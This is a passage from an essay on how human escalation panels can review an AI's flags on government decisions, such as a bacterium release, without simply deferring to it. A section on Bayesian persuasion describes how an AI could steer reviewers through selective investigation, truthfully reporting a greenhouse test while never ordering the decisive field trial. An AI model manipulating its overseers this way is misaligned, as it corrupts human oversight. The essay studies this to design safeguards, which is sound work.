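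When the suggestion was too harsh, the average distance was 1.38 marks under the colleague's label and 1.58 under the AI label. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimate that the AI label increased the distance by 0.30 marks (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22% of the average under the colleague's label. When the suggestion was too lenient, the averages were 1.93 and 1.81, and the adjusted difference of −0.11 marks was not statistically significant. But the confidence interval for lenient errors runs from −0.63 to 0.41, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh errors.

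A false flag resembles a harsh grade because both are too severe. If the pattern carried over to panels, reviewers would accept an AI's false alarms more readily than a colleague's, but would be no more willing to accept its false reassurances than a colleague's. This extrapolates far from a result about homework, and the interval for lenient errors is wide, so the difference between the two kinds of error is uncertain.

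The starting grade may have mattered more than its label. If every teacher had left the 5 unchanged, the average distance from the fair grade would have been 3 marks. When the 5 was labelled as a colleague's, the distance was 1.4 for harsh suggestions and 1.9 for lenient ones, even though the teachers could work out the fair grade by counting the correct answers. The AI label added 0.2 or 0.3 to the harsh figure. Nobody graded the exercise without a suggestion, so it is unclear how much of the 1.4 came from seeing the 5. But automation bias may be a small part of a larger problem, which is that people anchor on whatever answer they see first. The legal experiments mentioned earlier, in which people judged better if they gave a verdict before seeing a wrong AI assessment, are consistent with this.

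In both studies with planted errors, people who were comfortable with technology deferred more to the AI. The effect of the AI label on harsh grades was 0.49 marks for teachers who rated their technological literacy highly and close to zero for the rest, although this subgroup comparison is rough. In the emissions study, 1,230 participants had filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI beforehand, and those who viewed AI more favourably let more wrong figures stand. The sceptics rejected more correct figures but were still more accurate overall. These attitudes were not randomly assigned, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy.

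Beck and colleagues offered half the participants a bonus if they finished among the most accurate tenth, but it made no clear difference. Participants were also no more careful when the AI's first three suggestions were all wrong than when they were all right. A small amount of extra work did change their behaviour. Participants rejected fewer of the AI's figures if they had to type in the correct figure each time. They rejected fewer wrong figures but also fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy barely changed. Something similar could happen on a panel if a member who disagrees with the AI must write an opinion and a member who agrees need only sign.

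### Experiments with real AI predictions

Planted errors show whether people catch mistakes, but not how they treat an adviser that is usually right. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays from a set of 324 past patients. Along with the X-ray, the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers used the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the standard.

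The AI matched this standard better than 78% of the radiologists did. Seeing its probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average no closer to the specialists', because improvements in some cases were offset by errors in others. Radiologists improved when the AI gave a condition a very low probability, and got worse when it gave a middling one. They also got worse when, before seeing the AI's prediction, they had been confident that the patient did not have the condition.

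According to the researchers' model, the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight and wrongly treated it as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose a faint shadow makes a radiologist suspect pneumonia, and she then learns that the AI also predicts pneumonia. She becomes more confident, as though she had a second piece of evidence, when the AI's prediction may be based on the same shadow. A reviewer in the wheat case could make the same mistake if the greenhouse study worried her and she then counted the AI's recommendation as a further reason to worry.

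*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports a similar test with members of the public. In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 factual statements were true, with a link to a web search and the AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. Again, the overall scores were close despite large differences between cases. When the AI put the probability at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so they clearly added something. But when it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by following it.

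People also put in less effort when the AI gave a confident rating. They spent about 40% less time on a statement that the AI rated as certainly true than on one that it rated at 50%. But this drop in effort was not the main reason for their errors. In a second stage, which included a comparison group without AI predictions, it made people's own information noticeably less accurate only for statements that the AI confidently rated as false, where accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

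Overconfidence was a larger problem. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimate that removing people's overconfidence in their own information would raise their accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while removing their neglect of the AI's prediction would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, seem to have judged their own abilities about right and distrusted the AI. The researchers guess that professionals know their own abilities but discount outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. Two studies are not enough to establish that.

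### Ignoring good advice and missing bad advice

The teachers relied on wrong grades, and the fact-checkers relied too little on good predictions. These findings are compatible, because a single reviewer can make both mistakes. The reviewer who overruled the AI in ten random cases under-used it, in the sense that following it every time would have made her right in 90 cases instead of 82. She also let nine of its ten errors through. To avoid both mistakes, she would have to know which cases the AI had got wrong, and giving its advice more or less weight in every case wouldn't help her identify them.

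The experiments suggest why people are bad at picking those cases. People overrule the AI when they feel sure of themselves, and overconfident people often feel sure when they are wrong. They check less when the AI seems sure, so its confident errors get less scrutiny. Looking at the same evidence a second time can also feel like independent confirmation.

A panel could therefore dismiss a correct flag about the bacterium because its members trust their experience with older strains. The next month it could uphold a false flag about another organism because the brief was confidently worded and gave them no reason to look further. An observer might take the frequent disagreements with the AI in the panel's record as proof of independence.

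### From individuals to panels

The participants in these experiments worked alone rather than in panels, mostly quickly, and on cases with little at stake for them. The fact-checkers spent about 47 seconds on each statement and the radiologists under three minutes on each patient, whereas reviewers of a flagged decision might have a week. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. An escalation panel would differ from these experiments on all three.

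Expertise may also reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that found none tested experts on tasks from their own work. Three of the nine also tested such experts, and they found much less bias than the other six, several of which used online workers with no stake in the answer and a reason to finish fast. This is encouraging for a panel of specialists. The Greek teachers are a partial counterexample, since grading is their job, but they were grading an imaginary pupil in return for a 50-cent donation to charity.

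There are also reasons to expect panels to do worse than these results suggest, because voting can magnify a small bias that everybody shares. Suppose 54% of reviewers would catch a particular error if it came from a colleague, and 47% would catch it if it came from an AI. A majority of nine reviewers voting separately would catch it 60% of the time in the first case and 43% in the second. A difference of seven points between individuals has become one of seventeen points between panels. (These percentages are roughly what the Greek averages for harsh grades would imply if every teacher had either left the 5 alone or restored the full 8. Many surely did something in between, so they only illustrate the mechanism.)

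The panel would also find it hard to notice the problem. Beck and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who corrected a machine's suggestions made errors that were more systematic and less random than those of people who worked unaided. They add that when checkers have all seen the same suggestion, their agreement may make their work look better than it is. So a unanimous vote to uphold may be weaker evidence than a 6–3 vote by people who had never seen the brief.

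Still, a panel has an advantage over a single reviewer, because any member who notices that the field trial is missing can tell the others before they vote. The experiments do not show how often this happens, since their participants could not talk to each other. They also provide little evidence about how reviewers handle omissions, because in the two studies with planted errors the correct answer was always on the screen or could be found with a short calculation.

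### Steering rational reviewers without lying

Training might correct reviewers' overconfidence and anchoring, but *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) shows that someone who controls the investigation can steer even a perfectly rational judge without lying. In its example, a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible must report everything his investigation finds, but he can choose which tests to run and which witnesses to call.

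In terms of escalation, suppose 30 of every 100 flagged decisions are dangerous, and reviewers uphold a flag if they are at least 50% confident that the decision is dangerous. (This required confidence is separate from the threshold, which is a number of votes.) Suppose also that the AI's objective is to get as many flags upheld as possible.

If the AI investigates nothing, the reviewers think each of the 100 decisions has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and they release them all. If it investigates perfectly, they block the 30 dangerous ones. The AI gets the most decisions blocked with an investigation in between, which produces a warning for all 30 dangerous decisions and for 30 of the 70 harmless ones. A reviewer who sees a warning knows that half of all warnings are correct, so she is exactly 50% confident that the decision is dangerous, and she votes to block it. The panel therefore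 blocks 60 decisions, although every reviewer knows that only 30 are dangerous.

In the wheat case, the AI might order a greenhouse test to see whether the organism survives in untreated soil. Every dangerous organism survives, and so do three in seven of the harmless ones. The AI reports the result truthfully but never orders the field trial that would tell the two groups apart.

This investigation stops the reviewers from releasing 30 dangerous decisions but leads them to block 30 harmless ones. A reviewer who requires 50% confidence regards those two errors as equally bad, so the reviewers gain nothing by their own standards.

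Requiring more confidence limits what the AI can achieve. If reviewers must be 90% confident, at least 90% of the warnings have to be correct, and 30 dangerous cases can support at most 30 / 0.9, or about 33, warnings. In general, the highest share of flags that the AI can get upheld is

share of flagged decisions that are dangerous / required confidence

up to a maximum of 100%. If only one flag in ten is correct, as in the example at the start, the ceiling at 50% confidence is 20%. But if 30% of flagged decisions are dangerous and reviewers require only 30% confidence or less, they will uphold every flag with no investigation at all. People who think a miss is far worse than a mistaken override *should* require little confidence, so a panel that guards against catastrophes may be the easiest kind to steer towards blocking.

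The 60% result depends on many assumptions. The reviewers and the AI must start from the same estimate of 30%. The reviewers must know which investigation the AI chose and draw the correct conclusion from it, and the AI must report the result in full. A reviewer who is exactly 50% confident must uphold, or the figure will be slightly below 60%. The AI also needs a test with exactly the right rate of false warnings. The reviewers must have no other source of information, since a field trial of their own would defeat the scheme. If these conditions hold and the panel members all see the same evidence and require the same confidence, they will all vote the same way, so a panel of nine will be as easy to steer as a single reviewer.

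For Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to apply, the AI must also aim to have its flags upheld whether or not they are correct. Its developer presumably wouldn't intend this, but could produce something like it by accident, for example by rewarding the AI in training whenever a panel agreed with it. Real reviewers would also differ from the judge in the model. The experiments suggest that some would be harder to steer because they overrate their own information, and that others may be easier to steer because they count the same evidence twice.

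### Principals frame cases too

A sceptic can accept nearly all of this and still see no reason to keep the AI away from the case file, because somebody has to write the question and choose the evidence. Without the AI, that would usually be the minister's department, which wants the bacterium released and would emphasise the successful field trial over the greenhouse study. The reviewers would still share a source, but it would be the department of the minister they are supposed to check.

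The persuasion model supports the sceptic here. If the minister controls the investigation in the same example, her best plan is to investigate nothing. The reviewers then stay at 30% confidence and release all 100 decisions, including the 30 dangerous ones. When the AI controls the investigation, its bias causes 30 mistaken overrides and no misses. If a miss is much worse than a mistaken override, the AI's biased file is much better than no investigation, although reviewers who thought so would have required less than 50% confidence to override.

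The AI's account may also be more accurate. The radiology AI already outperformed most of the radiologists, and general-purpose models have improved a lot since the fact-checking experiment, which used GPT-4o in 2024. In the August 2026 version of the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026. With web access, it judged 86% of the statements correctly on its own. If people responded to its predictions as they had to GPT-4o's, they would be right only 83% of the time, so on questions like these, reviewers would make fewer mistakes if they deferred more.

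This is a good argument against assuming that deference is always harmful, but reviewers are still useful. When the radiologists could read the patient's clinical history, which the AI had never seen, their estimates came about 4% closer to the specialists'. A reviewer adds most when she knows something missing from the file, as a pathologist who has worked with the fungus for twenty years often will. And even a very accurate AI may raise mostly false alarms, as in the opening example.

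The sceptic's comparison also leaves out two differences between an AI and a minister. Reviewers know that the minister wants her project to go ahead, so they can discount what her department tells them, but they may not know whether the AI's account is slanted, or in which direction. A minister's bias also affects only her own decisions, and other ministers have different blind spots. If one AI system prepares the files for every ministry and tends to omit the downsides of doing nothing, it will tend to omit them for the bacterium, the next vaccine and the next dam, and no panel will have a differently written file to compare with its own.

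## What procedures keep the reviewers' judgment their own?

Crime laboratories, courts and scientific journals all have to keep people from simply adopting one party's account of a case, and an escalation panel can borrow several of their procedures. Members can judge the evidence before they see the AI's verdict, review unflagged decisions alongside flagged ones, and vote before they talk. The panel can also hear from someone assigned to argue the other side, and send out its own investigators. Each procedure limits a different source of influence, and each takes time or money.

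### Judging before seeing the verdict

In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer. An official inquiry found that circular reasoning had contributed to the error, as examiners who had Mayfield's print in front of them began to see its features in the print from the scene. The psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues developed a procedure called *linear sequential unmasking* to guard against this kind of error. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* explains that an examiner first studies the crime-scene print on its own and writes down its features. She sees the suspect's print only after that, and she must document any change to her first analysis.

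Later versions also set an order for other evidence. *Biased and Biasing* recommends that detectives watch camera footage before they read eyewitness statements. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, experts should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, so a pathologist examines the body first.

In the wheat case, each reviewer would read the greenhouse data and the minister's plan, write down how likely she thinks serious harm is, and then open the AI's brief. Because she would not yet know the AI's recommendation when she read the greenhouse study, she could not read the study as confirming it. Unmasking controls the order of the evidence but not its selection, so the field trial would still be missing.

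Many studies show that information about a case can bias experts' judgment. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments after being led to believe that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. A review quoted in *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies, in 14 forensic disciplines, that show confirmation bias. A machine's verdict can also bias experts. In a mammography study cited in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026), wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

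The evidence that unmasking solves the problem is much weaker. The FBI's laboratory moved towards a more linear approach partly because of the Mayfield inquiry. That shows a working laboratory can adopt the approach, but not that doing so reduces errors. The legal experiments mentioned earlier, in which giving a verdict first helped, are the closest thing to a test.

Besides adding reading, unmasking may lead a reviewer who has written "10%" to defend that estimate against a brief that is right. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment already trusted their own information too much. Forensic laboratories restrict how far an examiner may revise her first analysis, which makes sense because the suspect's print is not evidence of what the crime-scene print looks like. An AI's brief may contain real evidence about the case, so a panel should let members change their minds freely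 if they record which fact persuaded them.

These records would help measure how often reviewers copy the brief, a rate that was only assumed in the earlier examples. If ten reviewers' initial judgments differ from the brief's conclusion and four of them switch after reading it, those four may have found good evidence in the brief or simply deferred to it. Briefs with planted errors would help distinguish the two.

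### Mixing in unflagged decisions and known answers

If a panel reviews only flagged decisions, its members know the AI's verdict before they open the file. They can judge a case before learning the verdict only if the panel also receives some files that the AI did not flag. For hospitals that use one AI to check another, Abou Mrad and colleagues similarly recommend that clinicians review a random sample of the cases the checking AI passed, without knowing its verdict.

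Mixing unflagged decisions into the panel's files helps hide the AI's verdict from reviewers, but it is a very inefficient way to find dangerous decisions the AI missed. In the example at the start, the AI flagged 1,098 of 100,000 decisions. If the panel also reviewed 1,098 unflagged decisions, a file would be as likely to be unflagged as flagged, but the workload would double. The added files would have only about a 1% chance of including the one dangerous decision that the AI had missed.

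Hiding the verdict also withholds useful information. In the same example, 9% of flagged decisions are dangerous, compared with about one in 100,000 of the rest. Reviewers need to learn that a case was flagged, but they can learn it after recording a first judgment.

A designer can measure the panel's errors by giving it cases with known answers. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses this design to test AI systems that review scientific papers. For each of its collections, the systems review 45 copies with planted errors and 15 clean ones, so the researchers can count both misses and false alarms. The proportion of flawed cases matters because the same number of misses can mean very different detection rates. In a constructed example from Abou Mrad and colleagues, an AI judge disagrees with clinicians about 10 of 100 medical notes, missing five unsafe notes and raising five false alarms.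 The judge has caught 90% of the unsafe notes if there are 50 of them, but none if there are only five, although it agrees with the clinicians 90% of the time in both cases.

Planted errors can also show whether reviewers share the AI's blind spots. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a ratio for software testing that would work here too. It divides the checker's miss rate on the builder's own mistakes by its miss rate on mistakes planted by someone else. If reviewers miss 50% of the AI's own errors in a brief but only 20% of those planted by outsiders, the ratio is 2.5. A ratio of one would mean that they catch the AI's errors as often as the planted ones.

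Measuring how often a panel misses dangers takes many test cases. If a panel misses four of twenty planted dangers, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 44%. With twenty misses in a hundred, the range narrows to about 13% to 29%. The planted cases may also be easier or harder than real ones, and reviewers who know that some cases are planted may mistake a real emergency for a test. Decisions that have already taken effect are the most practical source of test cases because no official has to wait for the panel's review, although an expert may recognise a famous one.

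When nobody knows the right answer to a case, a designer can give it to two panels and see whether they agree. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS did this in 2014 and 2021 with about a tenth of its submissions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If two escalation panels disagreed that often, the outcome would depend about as much on the choice of panel as on the facts of the case.

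### Voting before talking

Discussion can undo the independence that the sealed brief protects. The nine independent reviewers in the earlier examples reach 90% accuracy by voting separately. If they speak in turn instead, and each of the other eight adopts the first speaker's view half the time, the first speaker has the same influence as the AI's brief had in those examples, and the majority is right only 73% of the time.

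Banning discussion would be a mistake too. If each of the nine reviewers has a 10% chance of knowing about the field trial that the file omits, there is a 61% chance that at least one knows, but less than one chance in a thousand that a majority of five or more do. A lone reviewer who knows about the trial will usually be outvoted unless discussion lets them tell the others.

One compromise is for reviewers to vote separately, discuss the case, and vote again. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) give a reason to vote before talking. Early judgments can anchor later ones, so a correction may arrive after a weak opinion has already begun to shape the decision. They propose a stricter remedy than voting, in which someone else would check each consequential judgment for evidence before it could count.

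The experimental evidence on feedback between reviewers is mildly encouraging. In *Analysis of noise and bias errors in intelligence information systems*, analysts scored the same threats several times in a session. Feedback from the group made their scores more consistent and brought them closer to the "actual" threat levels. But those levels came from information supplied by the expert who had designed the scenario, and feedback on scores differs from face-to-face argument. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that deliberation may lead AI judges to converge on a wrong answer, and the same could happen to human reviewers.

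Separate ballots will also show how much experts disagree. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an audit of 124 urology consultations in which three academic urologists, using the same guidelines and transcripts, reached only slight to fair agreement about which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful. A principal who sees a similar split on the first ballot will probably say that the panel doesn't know what it is doing. I think separate ballots are still worth using, because a discussion that hides the split doesn't make anyone more accurate.

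### An advocate for the other side

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, one of the models for Forethought's proposal, normally heard only the government's side from its creation in 1978. Chin's *Introducing Independence to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* describes the first hearing of its appeal court, in 2002, at which twelve senior government lawyers faced three judges and no opponent. One judge remarked that a reader of the transcript might think the court itself was the government's adversary.

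After Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance programmes that the court had approved, Congress created a panel of five part-time outside lawyers in 2015. These *amici curiae* ("friends of the court") have security clearances, and judges can appoint them to a case. The judges made 19 appointments from 2015 to 2020, with none in 2017 and nine in 2018. The court received about 1,200 applications a year, so judges made roughly one appointment for every 380 applications.

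Most applications are routine. The law requires an amicus only when a case raises a novel or significant question of law, and not if the court finds an amicus inappropriate. But Patel and Koreh (2021), in *Amici Curiae in the FISA Courts*, found that several cases that seemed to raise such questions had no amicus, and called the record "mixed at best". John Cline, the only member of the original panel with significant criminal defence experience in this field, resigned in 2017 without having had a case.

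Chin interviewed six current and former amici, two former judges and three former senior government lawyers. The amici had not seriously delayed intelligence collection, but their effect on privacy and civil liberties had been limited. The court decided which documents an amicus could see and whether she could consult the other amici, and she could not appeal. Three of the first five amici had worked for the Justice Department.

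The surveillance of Carter Page, an adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, is the closest parallel to the wheat case. Four judges approved the original application and three renewals without hearing an opponent. The Justice Department's inspector general later found basic errors in the applications, including the omission of facts in Page's favour. The case fell outside the categories for which Congress had intended amici. Even if appointed, an expert on surveillance law without access to the FBI's files would probably not have found the omissions.

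Use of amici has increased since then. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reported seven appointments in 2024, against 352 applications. A law passed that April requires the court to appoint an amicus when it reviews the rules for Section 702, a large programme for surveilling foreigners abroad, unless it finds this inappropriate or likely to cause undue delay. Amici took part in one such review, and ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, has published the resulting 2025 ruling.

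The court also scrutinizes applications more than its rate of outright refusals suggests. In 2024 it changed or refused, at least in part, about 26% of applications for electronic surveillance and physical searches. In 2025 the share was 39%, based on figures in a U.S. Department of Justice report: 82 modified, 15 denied in part and three denied in full, out of 257. Since there were only seven amicus appointments in 2024, the judges and their staff must have done most of that year's work without hearing an opposing advocate. Close reading lets them narrow an order, but it doesn't show them facts missing from the application.

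The prospect of an opponent may also matter. According to emptywheel's *In 2017 the Government Withdrew Three FISA Collection Requests* (2018), the government withdrew those requests rather than face review by an amicus. If that is right, the prospect of review had an effect that year even though no amicus was appointed.

An escalation panel starts in a better position than the court, because the AI and the principal already disagree. A paid advocate matters most when both sides leave out the same thing, or when one argues much better than the other. An advocate who always opposed the AI would often repeat the minister's case. It might be better for her to argue against whichever side is ahead on the first ballot, although nobody seems to have tried this on such a panel. Her fee would be small compared with the harm from a wrong ruling, but she would need time to prepare and access to everything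 the AI and the minister have seen.

### Investigators and the right to change the question

An advocate can argue only from facts that somebody has found. The inspector general found the omissions in the Page case by comparing the applications with the FBI's own records, and the judges had no comparable way to check. Chin proposes a permanent special advocate whose duties would include auditing applications after the court had approved them. A panel with its own investigators could make such comparisons before it ruled.

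Research on AI-written medical notes supports looking outside the file. Across eight designs described by Abou Mrad and colleagues, AI judges were good at noticing when a note contained something false or added, but they could barely tell a complete note from one with a fact removed. Telling them to check for completeness did not help. They improved somewhat only when they went through the original transcript and checked whether each fact appeared in the note. Human reviewers may be better at noticing omissions, but they too would need the equivalent of the transcript. In the wheat case, that is the literature on the bacterium rather than the AI's selection from it.

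Investigators would also weaken the AI's control over which tests are done. In the persuasion example, the AI got 30 harmless decisions blocked by ordering a greenhouse test but never a field trial. A panel that could order the field trial itself would not have to accept the AI's choice of test. A new trial might take a growing season, which is longer than any decision could be held, but investigators might find an existing trial in an afternoon.

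The panel should also be able to change the question. Wang and colleagues suggest that whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a recommendation. Following that suggestion, the AI would describe the danger and the panel would decide what to vote on. The panel could replace "Could the bacterium spread?" with "Would a release do more harm than losing the harvest?", and add the option of starting in one isolated valley.

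These powers have drawbacks besides delay. All nine members would rely on the same investigators, who could become another shared source of error. A panel that can rewrite the question can also start making agricultural policy, though requiring every option to address the flagged harm would limit this. I know of no direct test of either power on a panel like this, so the case for them depends mainly on how hard it is for members to notice what a file omits when they see only the file.

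### Can a second AI argue against the first?

A second AI could do some of the advocate's and the investigators' work within minutes. But models from different developers often make the same mistakes, so the second AI may not be independent of the first even if it comes from another developer.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers how the sentences in each of 1,000 pairs were logically related, and treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

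Forecasts show the same pattern. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, whereas human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3. By the effective-number formula, the three models count as about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people whose errors correlated at 0.2 would count as 2.1.

These models are well behind those of late 2026, but better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares hundreds of models and finds that the errors of more accurate models are more correlated.

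A counter-adviser does not need a vote, though. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but a panel that hears the argument for that answer has a chance to recognise it.

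*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested this kind of search by planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven that none found were all omissions, so a second AI may be least useful for catching the missing field trial, unless it searches outside the file. The study did not count false alarms, and a counter-adviser that raises fifty objections for every good one would waste much of the hold.

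How often every model fails at once depends on the subject. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), all 17 models failed together on about 5% of a set of mathematics problems, but each of 130 graduate-level science questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. A designer cannot infer this rate from the correlation between pairs of models and has to measure it directly in the panel's field.

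Kim and colleagues have the best evidence on combining AI and human reviewers. They had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, some written by the original human reviewers and some by GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. For 53 of the papers, they then simulated panels of three and counted the correct, significant and well-supported criticisms that only one panel member had raised.

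| Panel | Criticisms per paper | Useful criticisms that only one member raised |
|---|---|---|
| Three humans | 25.8 | 3.9 |
| Two humans and one AI | 21.4 | 3.9 |
| One human and two AIs | 17.1 | 3.5 |
| Three AIs | 12.7 | 1.8 |

Replacing one human with an AI did not reduce the number of useful points, but replacing all three cut it by more than half. Part of the drop occurred because the researchers limited each AI to five criticisms and set no limit for the humans. But the AIs also repeated one another. When the researchers paired criticisms from two AIs, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two humans and 5% for an AI and a human. An AI's criticisms therefore differ from a human's almost as much as another human's do.

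The AIs were often good reviewers. The scientists rated 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms as correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer of each paper. But the scientists also complained 37 times that an AI had called something missing when it was in the paper. A counter-adviser that made this mistake would have the panel's investigators looking for documents that were already in the file.

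Using an AI to filter the objections would be risky. When the researchers used another model to remove weak criticisms, the number of useful criticisms from the panel of three humans fell from 3.9 per paper to 1.9. Peer review differs from ruling on a catastrophe, and these papers had all reached publication. Still, the results support adding one AI from another developer to search for objections, without a vote or the power to remove anyone else's points.

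### Reviewers who hand their work to an AI

A panel can also lose its independence unintentionally. If five of nine reviewers paste each case file into the same AI assistant and adopt its answer, that answer determines the outcome of every case under majority rule, though the published vote would still look like the judgment of nine people.

Evidence from peer review suggests this is a realistic worry. Verma (2026) reports in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that more than half of the researchers in a recent survey said they had used AI tools while reviewing papers. That could mean anything from correcting grammar to handing over the whole review, so the figure doesn't show how many reviews an AI wrote. Wang and colleagues expect reviewers to hand over the work when they gain little from careful reviewing and a lot from their own research.

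The reviewers' AI assistants may also share a bias. Verma led a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 conference that had accepted fewer than a quarter of its submissions. Four models accepted nearly all the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. If assistants were equally lenient about flagged decisions, the reviewers who relied on them would all let dangerous ones through. Newer models may be stricter, but if they were all biased towards strictness, the reviewers' judgments would still not be independent.

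The simplest response is to ban reviewers from using AI. A ban would keep dangerous material, such as a virus sequence, out of commercial chatbots and preserve the reviewers' first judgment. A conference with thousands of unpaid reviewers working at home can hardly enforce one. An escalation panel could do so more easily, because it has perhaps nine members and can pay them to work in a room without their own devices.

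A permanent ban would also deprive reviewers of help, and it could lead those who still used AI to hide it, so nobody could measure that use. The AI conference AAAI tried open use for its 2026 meeting, giving each of 22,977 papers at least two human reviews and one AI review. Of the committee members and chairs who answered a survey, about one in seven said the AI reviews had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said they had not. The pilot did not show how many human reviewers also used AI privately.

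An escalation panel would probably do better to ban AI tools until every reviewer has recorded a first judgment, then allow open use of tools that the panel supplies and logs. Reviewers could still use AI to check the brief, and the log would show how many had asked the same model the same question. This works only if reviewers have enough time and pay to reach the first judgment themselves.

### One case from start to finish

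Here is how a panel of nine might combine these procedures in the wheat case. Nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. A clerk who answers to the panel seals the AI's brief and the minister's reply, so that neither side can revise its text later. He prepares a file with the release plan and the original data, and removes any sign of the flag. The choice of documents is still a kind of framing, and whether a clerk would choose more fairly than the AI is untested.
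2. The clerk adds three past decisions about engineered organisms, two unflagged and one with a known bad outcome. The reviewers know that some files are old cases but not which ones. Similar designs work for testing AI reviewers, but their effect on a human panel's vigilance is untested.
3. Each reviewer works alone and without AI. She writes down the probability of serious harm, her main reason, whether she would block the release, and what she would most like to know. The legal experiments give this step some direct support.
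4. The reviewers open the AI's brief and then the minister's reply, and record a second judgment after each. In this case the minister's staff wrote the reply with the same AI system, and it too omits the field trial.
5. Meanwhile, investigators look for the facts that the reviewers asked about. An AI from another developer searches for objections and missing evidence, and a human investigator checks whatever it finds. One reviewer had asked how long the bacterium survives outdoors, and the investigators find the field trial. Kim and colleagues' simulation supports adding one AI, though only for scientific papers.
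6. The panel meets. An advocate argues against the side that is ahead, and the members discuss the case and may change the question or add an option. They decide to vote on a national release and on a trial in one isolated valley. How much an advocate helps, and whether panels would rewrite questions wisely, are both untested.
7. The members vote again, separately and in secret.
8. The panel publishes its reasons, the tally at each stage and a list of the AI tools that its members used, leaving out any details that would help someone cause harm. It also scores its judgments on the old cases and adds them to its record.

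Suppose three of the nine members would have blocked the national release at first, six after reading the brief, and two after hearing about the field trial, which the brief had left out. If only the final vote were published, the public would see a 7–2 decision to release. The full tallies would also show that blocking gained three votes after the members read the brief and lost four after they heard about the trial.

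## How many votes should it take to block a decision?

After reading the AI's brief, six of the nine members in the wheat case would have blocked the national release. If the process had ended there, the minister would have lost under a threshold of five or six votes and won under a threshold of seven.

Requiring more votes to block a decision means that panels block fewer harmless decisions but let more dangerous ones through. Suppose that one in twenty flagged decisions is dangerous, and that each of nine reviewers votes to block 80% of the dangerous decisions and 30% of the harmless ones, with errors independent of the other reviewers' errors.

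| Votes needed to uphold | Dangerous decisions blocked | Harmless decisions blocked | Chance that an upheld flag is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.97% | 54% | 9% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 27% | 16% |
| 5 | 98% | 10% | 34% |
| 6 | 91% | 2.5% | 66% |
| 7 | 74% | 0.4% | 90% |
| 8 | 44% | 0.04% | 98% |
| 9 | 13% | 0.002% | 99.7% |

The last column depends heavily on how many flags are false. Out of 1,000 flags, 50 are right and 950 are wrong. A simple majority of five votes blocks 49 of the 50 dangerous decisions but also 94 of the 950 harmless ones, so about two-thirds of its blocks are mistaken. Requiring seven votes blocks only four harmless decisions but lets 13 dangerous ones go ahead.

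The last column averages close votes with lopsided ones, but close votes are much weaker evidence of danger. When exactly five members vote to uphold, the decision is dangerous only 4.5% of the time, slightly less than the 5% chance before anyone voted. At 6–3 the chance is 31%, and at 7–2 it is 80%.

### The best threshold

The best threshold depends on how likely a flag is to be right before anyone reviews it, how much evidence each vote provides, and how bad a miss is compared with a mistaken override.

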